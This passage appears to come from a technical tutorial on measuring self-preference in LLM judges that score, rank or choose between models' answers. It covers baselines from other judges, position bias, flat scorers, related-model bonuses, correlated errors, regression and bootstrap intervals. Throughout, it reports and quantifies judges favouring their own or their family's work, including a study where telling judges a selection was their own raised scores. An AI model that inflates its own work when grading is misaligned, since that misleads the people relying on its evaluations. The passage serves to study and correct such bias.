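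Splitting each ranking into pairwise choices avoids displacement altogether. When Terra chooses between its own answer and Opus's, the baseline should be how often the six judges that wrote neither answer choose Terra's, because that rate is free of both models' self-preference. Subtracting the baseline from Terra's rate of choosing itself, then adding these differences over its seven rivals, gives the number of places by which Terra lifts itself. Excluding the two models from the baseline is equivalent to leaving authors' self-scores out of the baseline for leniency.

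### Answer order

Pairwise choices often depend on which answer the judge sees first. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Random inconsistency can't explain the highest of these rates. If a judge picks a particular one of two answers with probability x, whichever order they appear in, its two verdicts differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability y will name different winners with probability y² + (1 − y)², which is at least 50%. If Gemma had judged entirely by position, its rate of 78.8% would mean that it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

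Newer judges are often much less affected by answer order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B and was generally smaller for frontier and reasoning models. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, a distance of 27.8 points, though on different data.

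The favoured position also varies, so no single correction works for every judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the answers in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it picked the second answer in both orders. Zarei and colleagues found that the favoured position can also depend on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs, but this fell to 7% when the article came after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

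The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. A judge that chooses by position then gives each answer one win, so its position bias favours neither author. Anand found that only about 16% of published papers comparing systems with LLM judges controlled for order, and that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second.

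Averaging the two orders also understates real preference, because a pair with two different winners counts as a tie. Suppose a judge follows position on 60% of pairs and decides the other 40% on content. On that 40%, it picks its own family's answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral judge. Its preference is 20 points on those pairs but only 8 points averaged over all pairs. Gemma may be a real example. Its average support for its own family was only 54.3%, but its family won about 70% of the pairs on which Gemma named the same winner in both orders, assuming Gemma reversed its choice as often on pairs that included its own family as on the rest.

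When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the overall family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 percentage points. They do not treat 21.1 as a corrected estimate, because steadier judges contribute more of the remaining pairs. If the discarded pairs had simply diluted the preference, it would have been about 9.4 points across all pairs instead of 6.7, so the changed mix of pairs and judges must explain part of the increase. The discarded verdicts probably contain little information about quality. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict, compared with 60% to 69% of the others. The 6.7-point figure is the better guide to how much favouritism changes the results of an evaluation that uses both orders.

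### Unsteady judges and false premiums

Rankings and choices only partly solve the problem of scale slopes. A judge that often decides by position or at random gives every author a win rate near 50%, or a mean rank near the middle. Its results are therefore flatter than other judges', just as bunched scores are. If the judge's own answers are weak, this flatness makes it seem to favour them.

In the four-family study, Qwen wrote the best answers and was the most consistent judge. The other judges' verdicts on Qwen's answers would therefore have been closer to 50% than Qwen's own even without favouritism. If a judge's sensitivity to quality is proportional to the share of pairs on which its verdict held, this difference in consistency accounts for about 2.5 of Qwen's 7.6 points. Across all four families, it accounts for only about 1 of the average 6.7 points, so most of the family preference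 remains.

The smallest effect in the medical study, Qwen 3.8 27B's, is weaker evidence of self-preference. The other judges gave Qwen's answers a mean rank of about 7.0, which is 2.5 places below the middle, while Qwen's own ranks put them 2.2 places below. A judge with no self-preference would produce the same gap if its mean ranks were just 13% closer to the middle than the other judges'. This can't explain the effects for the two GPT judges. Terra's answers were above the middle, so pulling ranks toward the middle would have moved them down, and Sol's were so close to the middle that they would hardly have moved.

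Flattening may also explain some of the mixed results in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *UDA*. Ten models judged pairs of answers, and each judge's choices produced a set of Elo ratings, the chess system in which the winner gains the points the loser gives up. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o rated itself 38% below the other judges' average for it, while the lighter model GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above. General leniency can't explain these gaps, because each judge's ratings always add up to the same total. Flattening could, if GPT-4o's answers were among the best and GLM-4-Flash's among the weakest. The percentages are also hard to compare with other studies' results because they depend on the arbitrary starting value of Elo ratings.

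Ties can also flatten results. If each tie counts as half a win, a judge that declares many ties pulls every author's win rate towards 50%. Zarei and colleagues let their judges answer "Equal", and the share of "Equal" verdicts ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 26% for GPT-5-mini, depending on the layout. The British exam studies did not allow ties, and in some, examiners who could not decide were told to toss a coin.

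### What a ranking leaves out

Ranks do not record how far apart answers are in quality. Suppose a judge's own answer deserves 8.0 and the judge adds half a point to it. If the nearest rivals deserve 7.0 and 9.0, the order stays the same and the ranking shows no favouritism. If four rivals deserve between 8.1 and 8.4, the judge's answer moves up four places. A rank bias therefore depends on how close the rival answers are in quality, as well as on how strongly the judge favours itself.

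This makes it risky to compare the eight medical judges by the size of their rank bias. Five of the models, including both GPT models, had average scores within a quarter of a point of one another on the 0-to-5 scale, so a small premium could have moved Sol up several ranks. Qwen 3.5 122B's average was almost 0.6 points below the nearest of the six stronger models, so the same premium would usually have raised its rank much less.

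Ranks also limit how large a measured bias can be. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers a mean rank of 2.0, so Opus could have raised them by at most about one place. Its measured bias was +0.97, almost the maximum, though Ansari and colleagues count it as only the fourth-largest of the eight effects. Opus might favour its own answers more strongly than Sol does, but this could not be detected from the ranks.

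Scores can still be useful even when judges' scales are very different. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that, even if nothing is known about how reviewers' scales are distorted, some estimators based on the scores outperform any estimator based only on the rankings. This contradicts the usual view that only the order of such scores can be trusted. A ranking also cannot show whether the top answer was any good. A study that collects both scores and rankings, as Ansari and colleagues did, can use the ranks to check for favouritism and the full table of scores to measure leniency and the premium in points.

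## Choosing the judges that serve as the baseline

Measuring how much a judge favours its own work requires other judges for comparison, whether the judgments are scores, ranks or pairwise choices. The result can change when those other judges change. Whoever builds the comparison panel has to decide how many models to include, which families to draw them from, how capable they should be, and what to do with a judge that performs badly.

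### How many judges

The panel needs at least three judges to fit the additive model, and at least four if each judge has its own scale slope. Adding more judges makes the estimate of the premium more precise, but not by much. Suppose the noise in each cell of the table is independent and has standard deviation σ. In the formula pᵢ = sᵢᵢ − rᵢ − cᵢ + hᵢ, the judge's score for its own work contributes a variance of σ². The row mean and the column mean contribute σ²/(n − 1) each, and the mean of the remaining scores contributes σ²/((n − 1)(n − 2)). The standard error of the premium is the square root of the total, which is 1.58σ for three models, 1.35σ for four, 1.14σ for eight and 1.09σ for twelve. It can't fall below σ, because a judge's score for its own work is a single cell however large the panel is.

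Going from three models to eight reduces the standard error by 28%, nearly as much as doubling the number of questions. But eight models require 64 judgments per question instead of nine, so adding questions usually reduces noise with fewer judgments. The better reason to use a large panel is that any one unusual judge, or any one judge related to the model being tested, has less influence on the baseline.

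### What related judges do to the premium

Suppose that two models from the same family each add a bonus f to the other's work. The bonus is realistic, since all four families in the study by Awuni and colleagues did better under their own family's judge. When one of these siblings is the judge under examination, the bonus it gives raises its row mean rᵢ by f/(n − 1), and the bonus it receives raises its column mean cᵢ by the same amount. The formula subtracts both, so if no other models on the panel are related:

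*error in the premium of i* = −2f/(n − 1)

If every model has one sibling on the panel, the bonuses also raise hᵢ, the mean of the scores that the other models give one another. Apart from judge i and its sibling, there are n − 2 models in pairs, and they exchange n − 2 bonuses. These are spread over (n − 1)(n − 2) cells, so hᵢ rises by f/(n − 1) and makes up for half of the loss:

*error in the premium of i* = −2f/(n − 1) + f/(n − 1) = −f/(n − 1)

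For a bonus of 0.6 points, the premium is too low by these amounts:

| Models on the panel | Every model has one sibling | Only this judge has a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ansari and colleagues' medical panel has the layout in the middle column, with two models from each of four developers. When every model has one sibling, the error is the same for all, so it doesn't affect which judge looks most biased.

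A mixed panel is worse for comparisons. Suppose six of seven models form three pairs, the seventh has no relatives, and f is again 0.6. Each paired model's premium is then 0.12 too low. The unrelated model's premium is 0.12 too high, because the bonuses among the pairs raise hᵢ while its own row and column contain none. If all seven judges favour themselves equally, the unrelated model will look more biased than the others by 0.24 points.

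### Leaving the family out

The remedy is to leave sibling scores out of the baseline. Step 3 then compares the judge's score for its own work only with scores from unrelated judges. Step 1 uses only authors unrelated to the judge, and compares the judge with other judges unrelated to both it and the author. In a panel of four sibling pairs, step 3 compares the judge with six others instead of seven, and each comparison in step 1 uses four instead of six. When families differ in size, the averages in step 1 no longer give every judge equal weight, so it is simpler to fit the additive model by least squares to the remaining cells.

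Leaving judges out of the baseline reduces precision only slightly in a panel of eight, where the standard error of the premium rises from 1.14σ to 1.17σ. With three pairs, it rises from 1.20σ to 1.27σ. With two pairs, the method fails because a leave-family-out baseline needs at least three families, just as the ordinary baseline needs at least three models.

The premium's meaning also changes, because it now compares how a judge treats its own work with how unrelated judges treat it. A judge that simply likes its family's style will rightly have a premium, but the premium doesn't show that the judge treats its own answers as special. The sibling scores that were set aside give an estimate of f, which is the judge's actual score for its sibling minus the score that the fitted model predicts. If the premium and f are both about 0.6, a taste for the family's style could explain all of the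 apparent self-preference.

Other studies deal with family ties between judges and the models they rate when they assign the judges. Brueckner and colleagues drew their three judges from three companies. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) did the same in *AlienBench*, a benchmark of imaginary creatures, reasoning that a mixed panel avoids self-preference. A mixed panel only dilutes it, though, since a model related to one of three judges still receives a third of that judge's bonus in its average score. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, went further and let no judge rate models from its own developer. That removes the bonus but leaves some models with two judges and the rest with three, so their averages need the same kind of correction for leniency as in *CompanionBench*.

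### Weak judges and flat scorers

A model can be a good judge without being a good author. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared 455 three-judge panels with the verdicts of three clinicians on 75 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The best panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. As an author, Llama 4 Maverick came last of the 25 models in the study, meeting 41% of the weighted criteria against 88% for the leader. The judges had a checklist of yes-or-no criteria approved by clinicians, which probably helped. A judge's own ability is likely to matter more on open-ended questions, where it has to work out what a good answer contains.

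Some judges perform too poorly to keep. Awuni and colleagues piloted a fifth model family, Falcon, but dropped it because its judge declared a tie in 88.5% of cases, against an average of 3.4% for the other judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges but left two small Qwen models out of its main profiles because both chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time.

Awuni and colleagues fixed their criteria before they calculated any family preference, and they reported results with Falcon included as a check. The timing matters because dropping one judge can rearrange everyone else's premiums. In the MT-Bench table of Zhu and colleagues, the obvious candidate is Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores hardly vary. These are the premiums from the four steps with and without it:

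| Judge | All five models | Qwen as author only | Qwen left out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.36 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.80 | +0.71 | +0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.95 |

Llama goes from the smallest premium of the four to the largest. Without Qwen, Llama is the flattest remaining scorer and also the weakest author, which together produce a false premium. With a separate slope for each judge, Llama's premium was only 0.04. A researcher who chose between these columns after seeing the results could present either Llama or GPT-5.2 as the most self-favouring judge.

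An exclusion rule should therefore use only evidence that has no bearing on self-preference, such as the spread of a judge's scores for other models' work, its share of ties, or how often its verdict stays the same when the answer order changes. Agreement with the rest of the panel is a poor criterion, because the judges that disagree may be the most useful ones to keep. The rule should also state whether an excluded judge's own answers stay in the set being judged. Keeping them is usually better, because they still help to show how lenient the other judges are.

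### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of nine judges would be very informative if each of them erred independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

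*effective votes* = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges at the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%), while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. The results were similar on two other sets of language questions and on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

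Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three sets of language questions with 32 newer models. They measured how closely the judges' votes matched the full spread of human opinion on each question. By that measure, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels, depending on the set. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0.

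Peer review is much closer to grading long answers than sentence labelling is. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight LLMs from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but the eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Judges in a cross-judging study should therefore score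 without seeing each other's marks.

Judges from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.93. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found a likely reason. Sharing a developer or architecture does make models' errors more alike, but larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they share neither. A panel of the strongest model from each company may therefore be one of the less independent panels available.

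Zinner (*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, 2026) argues that most of this overlap comes from question difficulty, because any set of models will fail together on hard questions. Across 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models fell from 0.498 to −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but could explain only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. The two studies probably measure difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, whereas Zinner's kind of adjustment normally infers difficulty from how the models perform. If difficulty is inferred that way, a question that people find easy but every model gets wrong counts as hard, and the adjustment removes the shared mistake from the correlation. Disagreement among people is the more relevant measure for a panel that stands in for human judgment.

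Shared errors distort the premium less than they distort the quality effect. If every judge, including the author itself, overrates an author's work by half a point, then sᵢᵢ and cᵢ rise equally and the premium doesn't change. But if the other judges all underrate the work and the judge being tested doesn't, its accurate score looks like a premium. Adding more judges that make the same error would only make that false premium look better supported.

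Li, Yu and Li made panels more varied by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two with models that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower out of 32. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains on new questions may be smaller. Such a search also needs human labels.

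### When the whole panel shares a taste

Suppose that model i writes in a distinctive style, with confident headings and long lists for example, and that its own judge overrates this style by t points. No other author writes that way. If a share w of the other judges have the same taste, the column mean rises by w × t, so the taste adds this much to the premium:

*premium due to taste* = t × (1 − w)

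With t = 0.8 and seven other judges, the premium is 0.8 if none of them favours the style, 0.46 if three do, and zero if all seven do. The judge gives its own answers the same score in all three cases. In the last case, the author's quality effect includes the whole 0.8, so its work looks better than it is. If every judge except the author's own favoured the style, the premium would be −0.8.

Judges on a panel do share tastes of this kind. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, reports that AI reviewers gave a scientific paper significantly higher scores after an LLM rewrote its style without changing the science. In the study by Contreras, three LLM judges and 151 people rated how much unrequested elaboration 25 models produced. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at only 0.44.

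Judges can also share the opposite bias. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that LLMs grading essays gave less credit for length than human markers did. The average human score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 for the longest, while the models' scores rose by less. A panel's bias may therefore differ in direction from one task to another.

Agreement among the judges can't rule out biases that they all share. The three judges in *AlienBench* agreed almost perfectly (0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which shows that they applied the labelling rules alike, but they would agree just as well if they all misread a rule in the same way. Contreras similarly objects that the usual safeguards, such as larger panels and agreement checks, deal with differences between judges but not with shared biases. Detecting shared biases requires comparing the judges' labels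 with an outside standard, such as human ratings or answers that can be checked.

### Average, median or weighted average

The average of the other judges is the natural baseline because it weights them equally. Without equal weights, leniency would not cancel out of the average gap, and the four steps would not match the least-squares solution. However, one unusual judge always shifts the average a little.

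A median ignores a single extreme score, but a median of raw scores mishandles leniency. These are the premiums in the four-model example when medians replace averages in steps 1 and 3:

| Judge | Premium built in | With averages | With medians of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

All four premiums come out too high. Step 3 compares B's score for its own answers with 8.0, 6.5 and 6.5, and the median of 6.5 does not reflect A's leniency. Each comparison in step 1 uses only two other judges, whose median and average are the same, so B's leniency stays at zero and nothing cancels the error.

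The solution is to subtract each judge's leniency from its scores and then take the median. Suppose seven judges' adjusted scores for an answer are 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.6, and the judge that gave 7.6 is a sibling of the model that wrote the answer and added 0.6 in its favour. The bonus raises the average by 0.09 but leaves the median at 7.0. The median is less helpful when many judges share a taste. If four of the seven overrate a style by a large amount, the average rises by four sevenths of that amount and the median by nearly all of it, so the median hides a premium that the average would partly reveal.

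The evidence for weighting judges by accuracy is poor. Kohli gave more weight to judges with better records and raised the majority vote's accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four sets of questions, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weights chosen to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on one set but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests why reweighting achieves so little. Three LLM judges repeated 81, 80 and 81 of the 84 errors made by another type of automated judge. A majority vote of the three could therefore avoid at most five of those errors, and no set of weights could avoid many more. Some of the errors may be disputable, since the human raters were often divided on the same items.

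Giving each model family equal weight is easier to justify because it needs no answer key and stops one developer from dominating the baseline. Eight of the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* are Qwen models, so a plain average would give Qwen 38% of the vote. Awuni and colleagues found that changing their panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a family-balanced panel. Balancing families limits favouritism between related models, but Kohli's results show that it doesn't make the judges' errors independent.

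For most panels, the average over unrelated judges is the best main baseline, with the median of the leniency-adjusted scores as a check. If the two baselines give clearly different premiums, one or two judges are usually responsible. Recalculating the premium with each judge left out in turn will show which ones.

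## Fitting the model to many questions and testing the premium

A table of means leaves out how much the scores varied from question to question, so testing whether a premium is larger than chance would produce requires the individual scores. A regression on those scores can also handle missing judgments and adjust for factors such as answer length.

### The regression

Some questions attract higher scores than others from every judge, so the additive model needs one more term. For judge i, author j and question t:

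sᵢⱼₜ = μ + aᵢ + qⱼ + dₜ + eᵢⱼₜ, when i and j are different models

sᵢᵢₜ = μ + aᵢ + qᵢ + dₜ + pᵢ + eᵢᵢₜ, for a judge's own work

The question effect dₜ is how far scores on question t lie above or below scores on the average question. The dataset should have one row per score, with columns for the score, judge, author, question and an own-work indicator, which is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues, with eight judges, eight authors and 620 questions, would have 39,680 rows.

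The own-work indicator can have a separate coefficient for each judge, which gives n premiums, or one coefficient for the whole panel, which gives a shared premium. If every judge scored every answer, the separate least-squares coefficients equal the premiums from the four-step hand calculation, and the shared coefficient equals their mean, which is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells.

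Replacing qⱼ + dₜ with a separate effect for every answer doesn't change the premiums in a complete table, but it removes some noise because the separate effects account for an author answering one question unusually well or badly.

A feature that affects every judge's score for an answer equally cancels out of the premium. In practice, when Awuni and colleagues added quality, style similarity, answer length and other controls to a regression on their pairwise data, the coefficient for a judge's own family moved only from 0.270 to 0.301 in log-odds. Length can still matter if some judges favour long answers more than others do. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was weaker on unusually long medical answers but stronger on unusually long consultations.

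A control has more effect if its value differs between judges for the same answer. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found each text, using the probabilities the judge assigned to its words. Controlling for this predictability reduced the own-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability may be why judges favour their own family's text, so the smaller figure is not a corrected estimate of favouritism. Such a control helps explain a premium, but the main estimate should leave it out.

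### Missing judgments

Judges sometimes return no usable score. When Anand switched to the longer prompts of MT-Bench's grading template, one judge returned so many empty replies that Anand dropped it from that comparison, along with 12 of the 50 questions.

Missing scores don't bias the premium if they affect a judge's whole row equally. Suppose half the questions are easy, and scores on them average one point higher than on the hard half. A judge that scores only the easy questions will have means half a point too high for every author, including itself, and step 4 subtracts the excess as leniency. But if the judge scores its own answers only on the easy questions and its rivals' answers on all the questions, the table of means shows a false premium of half a point. The regression avoids this error because it estimates the question effects from all the other scores.

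The regression can't correct for missing scores if a score's value affects whether it is missing. If a judge fails to return a score mainly when it would have given a low one, the remaining scores are too high on average, and the regression can't estimate by how much.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that self-preference can be estimated even if only some of the models serve as both judge and author. Estimating a judge's premium still requires that judge's scores for its own work and for some rivals' work, as well as other judges' scores for both.

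### Random author effects and leaked quality

So far the effects for judges and authors have been **fixed effects**, which take whatever values fit the data best. Many studies use **random effects** instead, treating the authors' quality effects as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. This shrinks each estimate towards zero, especially when the data are noisy or scarce. Shrinkage often improves predictions, but it can distort the premium.

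*Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (Bai, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) explains that this distortion is well known in research on schools. Suppose researchers want to know whether a course improves students' results, and good schools offer it more often. Shrunken school effects account for only part of the difference between schools, and some of the rest goes into the estimated effect of the course. In a cross-judging study, authors take the place of schools, and own work that of the course.

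If the model keeps only a share λ of every author's quality effect, the remainder leaks into the separate premiums:

*leaked quality in the premium of i* = (1 − λ) × qᵢ × n/(n − 1)

With λ = 1, quality differences don't affect the premium, and the result matches the four steps. With λ = 0, the model ignores quality, and the "premium" is the own-versus-rivals gap. In the four-model example, shrinking the quality effects by 20% would raise B's premium from 0.6 to 0.87 and lower D's from 0 to −0.27. Random judge effects similarly let leniency into the premium.

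An effect shrinks more when the data determine it less precisely. The usual formula for λ is the variance between authors divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of an author's mean. If the authors' quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a standard error of 0.25 gives λ = 0.8, while a standard error of 0.05 gives λ = 0.99. The leak is therefore mainly a problem for studies with few questions.

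When the table is complete, random effects don't bias the estimate of a shared premium. Every author has the same proportion of own-work scores, one in n, so the own-work indicator is uncorrelated with quality.

Fixed effects are the simplest remedy when the model has separate premiums or the table is incomplete. Another is to keep the random effects and add each author's average value of the own-work indicator as an extra variable. This gives the same coefficient as fixed effects in a linear model, but the two methods differ slightly in nonlinear models, such as those for yes-or-no verdicts. For nonlinear models, Bai and colleagues prefer the extra variable because fixed effects can be biased when each group has little data.

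### A shared premium that came from two flat scorers

Chae and colleagues fitted a model with random effects to data from their study of story elements. Ten LLMs each chose 20 elements from a pool of 200 and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. All ten then scored every selection three times on four criteria, without knowing which LLM had made it, for 9,000 judgments.

The model estimated a shared premium of +0.181 on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23), after accounting for judges, authors and individual selections. This equals the average of the ten raw own-versus-rivals gaps, as expected in a complete table, so the regression added only the interval.

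Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used just two neighbouring marks for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Without them, the shared premium fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06). Nearly the whole premium therefore seems to come from these two judges, even though in the raw scores Llama rated its own selections only 0.04 points above its rivals' and Mistral rated its own 0.08 points below.

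We can work out how from the published averages. The other eight judges' raw gaps average 0.23, although their shared premium is almost zero. Each gap compares a judge's own selections with those of nine rivals, including Llama and Mistral. If these two rivals account for the difference, the eight judges scored Llama's and Mistral's selections about 1.03 points below the other models' selections. A fair judge in Llama's or Mistral's position would then have a gap of about −0.92, which is eight ninths of 1.03 because one of its nine rivals is the other weak selector. The two judges' actual gaps average −0.02, so the additive model gives them a mean premium of about 0.90. Two premiums of that size add 0.18 to the average of a panel of ten.

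Real favouritism could produce the same average if both judges gave their own weak selections a bonus of about 0.9 points. The four criteria make it possible to tell the explanations apart:

| Criterion | Gap expected from a fair judge | Actual mean gap of Llama and Mistral | Resulting premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | +0.58 | +0.39 | −0.19 |
| Dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another) | −1.46 | −0.03 | +1.43 |
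| Coherence | −1.66 | −0.44 | +1.22 |
| Tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) | −1.14 | 0.00 | +1.14 |
| Average | −0.92 | −0.02 | +0.90 |

If Llama and Mistral had given their own work a general bonus, it would have raised their gaps on all four criteria. But on originality, where the eight judges rated the two models' selections above average, they gave themselves less credit than a fair judge would have. Their gaps are closer to zero than expected whether their selections were strong or weak, as a low scale slope would produce. The slope formula predicts a false premium of 0.92 for a completely flat judge with selections this weak, close to the 0.90 here. The two models could still have favoured themselves on only the other three criteria, but that favouritism would have had to cancel the expected gap almost exactly on two of them.

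The figure of +0.003 is therefore a better estimate of average self-preference in this study than +0.181. Chae and colleagues excluded the two judges because of the spread of those judges' marks, which isn't directly related to self-preference.

They also refitted the model to all ten judges, letting the premium vary between judges. The estimate stayed at +0.181, but its 95% interval widened to −0.08 to +0.44. They had calculated the original interval by assuming that all ten judges had the same premium. The wider one accounts for differences between the judges, though flat scoring probably caused some of those differences.

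In a separate experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The own-work label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the real author made no significant difference. A study of the premium should therefore keep such labels out of its prompts.

### Resampling whole questions

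Scores for the same question are not independent. If GPT answers a question badly, every judge will tend to score that answer low. Each judge's score is also part of the baseline for the others. Treating the scores as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

Suppose a judge's premium varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 point, and rerunning the judge on the same question adds a standard deviation of 0.3. Scoring 80 questions three times each gives a standard error of 0.11 points for the average premium. Treating the 240 results as independent gives 0.07.

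A **cluster bootstrap** avoids this error by resampling whole questions:

1. From the T questions in the study, draw T at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the scores belonging to each question drawn.
3. Recalculate every premium.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of each judge's results as its interval.

Awuni and colleagues resampled their 194 prompts 2,000 times in this way. They estimated an overall family preference of 6.7 percentage points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The method needs a reasonable number of questions, because resampling ten gives a poor estimate of the variation among hundreds.

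When the table is complete, it is quicker to apply the formula pᵢ = sᵢᵢ − rᵢ − cᵢ + hᵢ to each question separately and average the results. This gives the same premium because the formula only adds and subtracts means. The standard error is the standard deviation of the question-level results divided by the square root of the number of questions. Ansari and colleagues did something similar with ranks. Because each judge's ranks are used in the other judges' baselines, they averaged the eight judges' biases within each question before calculating an interval across questions.

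The default standard errors from a mixed model may not solve the problem, because they depend on the model describing the dependence correctly. A model with only judge, author and question effects doesn't account for all judges seeing the same good or bad answer. Bai and colleagues recommend a cluster bootstrap partly because it makes fewer such assumptions.

### Testing many judges at once

If none of eight judges favoured itself, testing each one at the usual 5% level would give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent tests. The Holm method keeps that chance at or below 5%. With eight judges, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Ansari and colleagues used this correction, and all eight judges' rank biases remained significant.

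The correction mattered more in the tests of whether revealing the authors' names changed each judge's self-preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest change, a fall of 0.24 places, but its corrected p-value was 0.063. Only Claude Opus 5's smaller but more consistent fall of 0.11 places remained significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Awuni and colleagues applied to their four families, is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of significant findings that are false. It suits a first search for judges worth investigating, while Holm's method is safer for a public claim that a particular judge favours itself.

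Choosing the largest premium in a panel and testing it alone is also multiple testing, even if only one p-value appears in the results. The same applies to trying several criteria or baselines and reporting only the most striking result.

### A judge's lasting tastes

Adding more questions reduces random noise but doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for a particular author. In the additive model, that preference is part of the noise, even though it has the same sign across questions.

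If the errors in the cells are independent, the formula for the premium's variance reduces to one fraction:

*variance of the premium* = (n² − n − 1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × *variance of one cell's error*

The fraction is 1.83 for four models and 1.31 for eight. The error in one cell has two parts:

*variance of one cell's error* = *variance of lasting tastes* + *variance on one question* / *number of questions*

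Suppose the judges' lasting tastes have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the noise on a single question has a standard deviation of 1. In a panel of eight, the premium's standard error is 0.26 with 100 questions and 0.23 with 10,000. A bootstrap over questions would give standard errors of 0.11 and 0.01, because it resamples the questions but keeps the same judges with the same tastes.

The bootstrap interval is still correct for the narrower purpose of showing how far the premium might move if the same panel graded new questions of the same kind. A claim about LLM judges in general requires treating the judges as a sample too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners' responses, draws this distinction with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing for separating sources of error. It advises treating the models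 as fixed if a study concerns a specific set of them.

The choice makes a large difference to the medical study. The pooled rank bias of 1.22 places has an interval of 1.18 to 1.26 across questions, but treating the eight judges' biases as a sample widens it to about 0.47 to 1.97. Even that may be too narrow, because the eight models come from only four developers. Self-preference remains the likely explanation, since all eight biases are positive. If ordinary tastes were equally likely to raise or lower a judge's ranking of its own work, all eight would be positive in only about one in 256 panels.

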